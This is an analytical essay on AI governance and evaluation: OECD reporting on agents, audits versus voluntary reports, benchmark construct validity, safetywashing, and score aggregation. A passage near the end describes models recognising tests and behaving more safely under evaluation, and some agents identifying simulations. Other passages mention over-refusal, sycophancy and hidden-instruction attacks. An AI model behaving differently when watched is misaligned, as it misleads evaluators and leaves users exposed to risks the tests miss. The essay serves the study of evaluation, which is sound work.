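The most specific results so far concern agents. OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other software it connects to.

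Only eight of the 26 organisations described assessing the whole system. That is low, because the damage an agent can do depends on what the whole system allows it to do. A ranking tool that only displays a list is much less dangerous than one built on the same model that can also send rejection emails and delete files. But the figure is based on what organisations described, so some of the other 18 may assess the whole system without having mentioned it, and some of the eight may do it badly.

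### What the OECD checks

The OECD does not verify the reports it publishes; each organisation attests that its own information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that staff confirm only that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The page listing the reports carries a similar disclaimer, and adds that a listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that it follows the G7 code.

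The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. Nobody at the OECD is looking for such cases, so a journalist, a regulator or an employee would have to discover them. Inconsistencies are also harder to identify when a report is vague. If a company has written only that it "takes fairness seriously", it is hard to think of an action that would contradict its report.

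The OECD openly states the limits of its role, which are reasonable for a small secretariat with no power to inspect anyone. But companies could use the listing in misleading ways. A maker of hiring tools could truthfully advertise that it "reports under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process", and many recruiters would take that for a seal of approval.

### How much of HAIP overlaps with EU law

A company's voluntary report is more believable if the company must prove the same things to a regulator. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared the questions in version 2.0 with the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, written by two people from CeSIA, reports that 80% of the questions refer to requirements covered by EU rules, and that 58% of those align strongly or partially.

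The 58% is a share of the 80%, so about 46% of all the questions have strong or partial alignment with EU rules. Most have weaker alignment or none.

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice has to describe how it evaluates its models for severe risks, and it can save work by using much of the same evidence to answer the OECD's questions. Publishing those answers is also useful, because much of what companies prepare under EU rules goes to regulators and stays confidential.

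However, two texts matched in the mapping can deal with the same subject but have very different requirements. A company can satisfy the OECD's question about testing with a paragraph on its approach, which would fall far short of the tests that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. The OECD warns on its list that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

### Voluntary reports and independent audits

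Whether the law requires a check is a separate question from whether an outsider carries it out, though people often discuss voluntary reporting and independent audit as opposites.

| | The organisation's own account | An outsider's check |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | HAIP report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Required by law | Most AI Act assessments of hiring tools, from December 2027 | New York City bias audit |

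Voluntary reports have several advantages. They can cover organisations in countries with no audit law, and matters that an outsider would struggle to test, such as who in a company can stop a release. Business at OECD, which represents employers, favours the framework because companies that operate in many countries can follow common practices and expectations. A voluntary scheme can also start before anyone has agreed on metrics, and agreement may take years for agents. Organisations are probably more candid about their weaknesses when their answers can't lead to a fine, although the first HAIP reports show little sign of this.

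The case for audits is that the company does not choose what outsiders learn. An auditor can ask for the log of last year's applications, recalculate the impact ratio and publish the result even if the company would rather keep it quiet. In a HAIP report, the company can leave the ratio out.

Most of the failure in New York happened outside the audits. Employers decided whether they needed one, and the city seldom noticed when they got that wrong. A law that covered every employer using a scoring tool, however much weight its recruiters gave the score, would close the first gap. Inspectors could narrow the second by asking employers what software they used. The audits' own weakness is that they produce only a handful of ratios and leave out the complaints, records and responsibilities that make up most of accountability.

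*Null Compliance* studied employers, but auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they examine usually pay them and can hire someone else next year. According to AI Audits USA, a 2025 study found that three firms had produced more than half of the published New York audits. One response is to give auditors less room for judgement. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that they check a system against fixed criteria. For the New York law, it sets criteria for the comparison of outcomes between groups, the company's governance and its assessment of risks. These would cover far more of accountability than the impact ratio does, and an auditor who had to report on each criterion would find it harder to overlook a valuable client's problems.

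How independently a claim is checked should depend on who would be harmed if it were false. A company's own account of how its safety committee works will usually do, since readers mainly want to learn from it. But when an employer relies on an impact ratio to choose a tool that will sort 200,000 applications a year, someone other than the seller should have calculated the ratio, because a wrong figure would harm applicants, who had no say in the choice.

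Companies could also easily combine the two methods. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies identify any parts of their HAIP reports that an independent auditor has reviewed, and give the auditor's name, the date and the findings. The maker of the ranking tool could describe its complaints procedure in its own words and also report that a named firm had tested version 4.2 on 12,000 applications in March and found an impact ratio of 0.84. A recruiter would then know that an independent auditor had checked the test result but not the description of the complaints procedure.

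## Whether the scores support the claims made from them

The maker of the ranking tool can draw the wrong conclusion from an impact ratio of 0.84 even when an independent auditor has calculated it correctly. To claim from that figure that "our AI is fair", the maker also has to show that similar shortlisting rates are a good sign of fairness. Psychologists developed ways to examine this kind of inference for personality and other qualities that nobody can observe directly. They call the quality a test is meant to measure a *construct*, and the degree to which the test measures it *construct validity*.

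### Coverage, agreement and independence

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies construct validity to fairness in computer systems. One of its examples is software that selects American patients for programmes of extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but need is hard to measure, so the software predicted each patient's future costs instead. Black patients had cost much less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the fault, since software can predict costs well and still fail to identify the patients with the greatest needs.

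*Content validity* is how well a test covers the construct it is meant to measure. A robustness test that includes only spelling mistakes covers little of what "robust" means, because it leaves out applicants who try to cheat.

*Convergent validity* is a measure's agreement with other measures of the same thing. One American teacher got a low score from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents, which is a reason to doubt the model. Agreement is weaker evidence when the measures share a fault. Two tools that both count arrests as crimes will tend to agree about who is likely to reoffend, and both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

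A test has *discriminant validity* if its scores are independent of measures of other things. If models do better on a bias test whenever they get better at reading, the test may be measuring reading.

Jacobs and Wallach also look at whether repeated measurements give similar scores (another teacher got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next) and what happens once people use the scores. They treat validity as a matter of degree that has to be argued for, so nobody can certify a test as valid once and for all. The same impact ratio can be a good measure of equal selection but a poor measure of whether rejected applicants get a hearing.

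Fairness is especially hard to measure because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over fairness metrics that cannot all be satisfied at once are really disputes about values. Debating them in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it affects. Jacobs and Wallach want anyone who measures fairness to state what they mean by it. That would make a claim easier to check, but it doesn't settle who should choose the meaning.

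### How 445 benchmark papers justify their tests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well creators of language-model benchmarks make this kind of argument. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search of titles and abstracts for benchmarks and language models left 2,189. An AI model then screened out papers that did not qualify, leaving 522. Finally, 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

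| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition.

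A more basic problem is the lack of statistical analysis. Suppose one model gets 83% on a benchmark of 300 questions and another gets 80%. If the two results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 6 points either way, so the second model may well be the better one. Readers who see only the two scores in a paper may conclude that the first is better.

Two experts each read 46 of the papers and their answers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. Still, disagreement between the experts could not plausibly be large enough to raise the 16% figure to a majority.

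Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- define the thing to be measured
- measure it and nothing else
- choose questions that represent the whole task
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for questions leaking into training data
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the errors that models make
- justify the benchmark's validity

They try the list out on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and find the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics. They are more doubtful about citing it as evidence of logical reasoning in general. That claim also needs an argument that connects word problems to other kinds of reasoning.

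### Whether tests with the same label agree

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues published *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They read the paper that introduced each benchmark to find what it was supposed to measure, then grouped benchmarks with similar aims under labels such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four that were too sensitive to the format of the answers, which left 48.

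Tests of abilities such as reasoning agreed with each other fairly consistently, but safety tests often didn't. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between tests with the same label were frequently close to zero or negative. A company may therefore be able to choose a "bias benchmark" on which its model scores well.

Agreement between benchmark results sometimes depended more on how the benchmarks scored answers than on their subject. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label. Gender-bias and race-bias results from the same benchmark were also more alike than gender-bias results from two different benchmarks.

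BBQ, the question-answering test for stereotypes, produces a bias score and an accuracy score, and people report accuracy more often. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. When a question doesn't identify who struggled with the maths test, a model can wrongly name the woman because of prejudice or poor reasoning, and either mistake lowers the accuracy score equally. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

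Some tests did work as their designers intended. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so tests of refusal and of over-refusal ranked them in nearly opposite orders. Reporting both results gives a much better picture of a model's caution than reporting either alone.

Safety tests can agree only weakly and still be well made. The Apgar score for newborn babies combines five signs that need not rise and fall together, and "bias" may similarly cover several separate tendencies. If so, a company that has tested for only one of them cannot say that it has tested for bias.

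Even a single benchmark can measure several qualities at once. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, studied 81 models' answers to 398 items in HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. The items are 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers held back a fifth of the answers and predicted them clearly better when they assumed that each model has a separate tendency to refuse each kind of request than when they assumed it has one general tendency.

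Suppose one model passes everything except the copyright items, and another passes the copyright items but complies with 100 of the other requests, including some about chemical weapons. Both score 75%, though almost everyone, except perhaps publishers, would prefer the first model.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

When a developer trains a larger model, its safety scores often rise along with its other scores, and the developer can advertise this as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this practice and measured how many safety benchmarks allow it. The paper applied principal component analysis to the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. Each model's capability score was its value on this combination, which captured about 71% of the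 variation. The paper then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | Bias | 0.77 |
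| BBQ, when the text does not give the answer | Bias | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA resembled ability tests in this respect. The negative correlations are just as important, because more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. A rise in capability can therefore make a model safer in one respect and more dangerous in another.

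The choice of formula alone can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, squares the gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose model A is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, while model B is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But A's average score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and B's is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, where lower is better, and the whole difference comes from accuracy. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

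A safety property can matter even when scores on it correlate highly with capability. If a larger model misreads fewer CVs, applicants benefit, whatever the reason. But the correlation undermines the developer's claim to have done something for safety beyond making the model more capable. An employer choosing between two tools may not care about that, but a regulator who wants to know whether safeguards are keeping up with capability should. Ren and colleagues recommend that people who create new safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability, and that developers stop citing highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of safety work.

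Later results broadly support them, though how strongly a safety score correlates with ability can depend on the metric. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often agreed more with ability tests than with each other. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, models label recorded agent sessions as safe or unsafe. The headline R-Judge score correlated with general knowledge at 0.76, but the share of harmless sessions that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16, even though both measures came from the same answers.

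That headline score, called F1, has a worse fault. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the sessions are unsafe. A program that labelled every session "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results had lower F1 scores, although all five could tell safe from unsafe sessions to some extent.

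Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, but was one of the weakest of the 18 models on a difficult science test. It was also among the worst at resisting instructions hidden in the material it read. It may therefore have ranked first partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted.

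Wang and colleagues also show how small samples can mislead. They found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

### Combining scores into one number

A buyer who wants one figure for "trustworthiness" has to combine several scores, and which system ranks first can depend on how they are combined. Suppose system X scores 0.95 on four principles and 0.40 on the fifth, while system Y scores 0.80 on all five. X ranks first if the scores are averaged (0.84 to 0.80), but Y ranks first if each system is judged by its lowest score.

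| Rule | System X | System Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.84 | 0.80 | X |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 | Y |
| Geometric mean | 0.799 | 0.800 | Almost level |

The average lets a gain on one principle make up for an equal loss on another. X is 0.40 behind Y on the fifth principle but 0.15 ahead on each of the other four, or 0.60 in total, so it has the higher average. The minimum does not allow this, and X would still rank below Y if it scored a perfect 1 on the other four.

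The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, lies between the two. Doubling one score and halving another leaves it unchanged. If X scored 0.41 on its weakest principle instead of 0.40, it would move ahead of Y. A single zero makes the whole result zero, so all 12 models in the first COMPL-AI study would have scored zero for transparency because none of them had a watermark.

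Weights raise the same problem. X leads on a simple average, where each principle counts for 20%, but Y leads if the fifth principle counts for more than about 27%. No calculation can show which rule is right. If the fifth principle is energy use, many people would accept X's low score in return for better results on the other principles. If it is fairness, using the average means accepting that better privacy and security can compensate for discrimination, which a rejected applicant might reasonably dispute.

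Averages also hide how the parts are distributed. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, averages five benchmarks, including HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues found that models passed an average of 92% to 94% of items on three of them, or on the parts that concern harmful requests. A model that improves by 10 points on HarmBench gains only 2 points overall, which a reader may take for a tie. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that an agent that occasionally fails in repeated runs may be unacceptable even if its average is high.

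Raza and colleagues therefore report a separate result for each of their eight dimensions. When a particular decision requires a single figure, they require the weights to be set before scoring and justified for that use, which stops a company from trying several sets of weights and publishing the one that gives the best score. They also limit how far a good result can make up for a bad one. For instance, a system gets at most 1 out of 4 for human oversight if it asks for confirmation in fewer than 80% of the cases where it should. Somebody still has to choose the 80% threshold, but readers can see it and object to it.

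### How a good test stops being informative

A test can have high construct validity when researchers publish it and lose that validity later. One cause is that models train on its questions. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions without having trained on them. If it has memorised the answers to 300, it will get those 300 right and about 420 of the remaining 700, for a score of 72%.

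Bean and colleagues consider such contamination likely even when developers act in good faith, because training data comes from the internet, where researchers also publish benchmarks. They suspect it raised scores on GSM8K, since models did noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same kind. They advise benchmark authors to keep some questions secret and to test for contamination from the start. Raza and colleagues discard a benchmark if their measure of contamination reaches 0.40.

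Scores can also rise because developers optimise for them, even if no test questions have leaked. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a tool, each with a true accuracy of 80%, tests them all on the same 500 questions and keeps the best. Chance will lift the winner's score to about 83%. On a new set of questions, it would score about 80%.

People also change their behaviour to suit a score. In O'Neill's example, schools distort their teaching to produce exam results. Similarly, a maker may adjust its shortlist until the impact ratio passes.

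The third cause is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model takes an unsafe action in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of tasks it suspects are tests, and it correctly suspects 90% of the tests. Evaluators will see unsafe actions in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of their trials, while users will see them about five times as often. Running more trials would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the 10% rate that users see.

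New questions help against memorisation, but they don't prevent a model from recognising a test if they look as artificial as the old ones. In the joint exercise on agents by the international network of government institutes, some agents identified their environment as a simulation. Their recognising it doesn't show that they behaved better as a result. A model might also behave worse if it treats a scenario as fictional and therefore harmless. To measure the effect, evaluators would need to compare tests that differ only in realism, or compare test results with records of ordinary use.

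All three problems contribute to what policymakers call the evaluation gap. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts prepared with the support of over 30 countries and international organisations. The safety report concludes that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world, either because test results are inflated or because test conditions differ too much from real ones. The second explanation fits the finding that under a tenth of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks.

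### When an imperfect metric is good enough

Every measure of an abstract quality is imperfect, but the usual alternative to using one is to rely on the seller's description. Jacobs and Wallach discuss income as a measure of social and economic status. It misses wealth and education, and it ranks a rich student with no salary too low, but it reliably distinguishes a chief executive from a barista. A crude metric can likewise distinguish a very bad ranking tool from a decent one, even if it cannot show which of two decent tools is better.

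Metrics are most useful for exposing failures. If a model gives a tester working instructions for a weapon, it has done something dangerous, whatever the benchmark measures. A pass is much weaker evidence of safety, because the next request may succeed. But a failure is only this informative when it is harmful in itself. One test in the study by Desai and colleagues asks models to use details such as people's education, race and sex to predict whether they earn more than $50,000, and marks a model down if its predictions differ between groups. A model may score worse on this test because it knows about real pay gaps. A failed test can also come from an ambiguous task or broken test software, so evaluators should read some of the failed answers before they report a fault.

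The other main defence of imperfect metrics is that they can still be used to compare systems. This holds only when the systems take the same test in the same way, the gap between them is larger than chance would produce, and the test's faults affect both about equally. The last condition is often met when a company compares two versions of one tool. The Brier score, for example, can be a fair way to compare two methods of calibrating the same model, because accuracy may hardly change, but it misleads when people compare a small model with a large one. Ren and colleagues doubt that advice about proper use is enough, because researchers have tended to ignore such advice once a benchmark became popular.

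The ranking tool's impact ratio meets these conditions if the maker calculates it for the old and new versions on the same 12,000 applications. A fall from 0.84 to 0.65 would be a good reason to delay the release. But the maker could not use the 0.84 to claim its tool is fairer than a competitor's if the competitor's ratio came from different applicants and a different cut-off.

### Proposed remedies

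Checking a new benchmark for validity has become easier. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so anyone who develops a new bias test can run it on some of the same models and see whether the results agree more with other bias tests or with tests of reasoning. This could catch a mislabelled test before companies start to quote it, though it won't settle what bias is.

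Tiedrich's roadmap, published on the OECD's AI policy site in July 2026, is for policymakers as well as researchers and gives her own views rather than the organisation's. Analysis Group's *Affiliate Lee Tiedrich Charts a Path Toward Closing the AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) lists three of its five steps: balancing standard tests with customised ones, testing applications throughout their life cycles, and tailoring evaluations to the different organisations that build, supply and use AI. For hiring software, the maker of the language model could run standard tests, the maker of the ranking tool could test the whole product, and each employer could check results among its own applicants every few months. Small employers would probably need help, because few have enough applicants for a precise ratio or staff who can calculate one.

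Publishing the details of an evaluation helps outsiders check the claims made from it, but can make the test less reliable. In a post that UK AISI lists alongside the international network's July 2026 guidance, Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods. It would still withhold some material, such as questions about weapons or cyberattacks, to prevent misuse and to keep it out of training data. Readers then have to trust the evaluator about what they cannot see, which is easier if the evaluator is independent of the developer.

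France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first identify who has to make the decision and which results would change it. An employer considering the ranking tool for nursing jobs could decide in advance to reject it if it misreads more than 2% of foreign nursing qualifications. The employer would then need a few hundred CVs with such qualifications and someone who can read them, and could ignore the model's score in mathematics.
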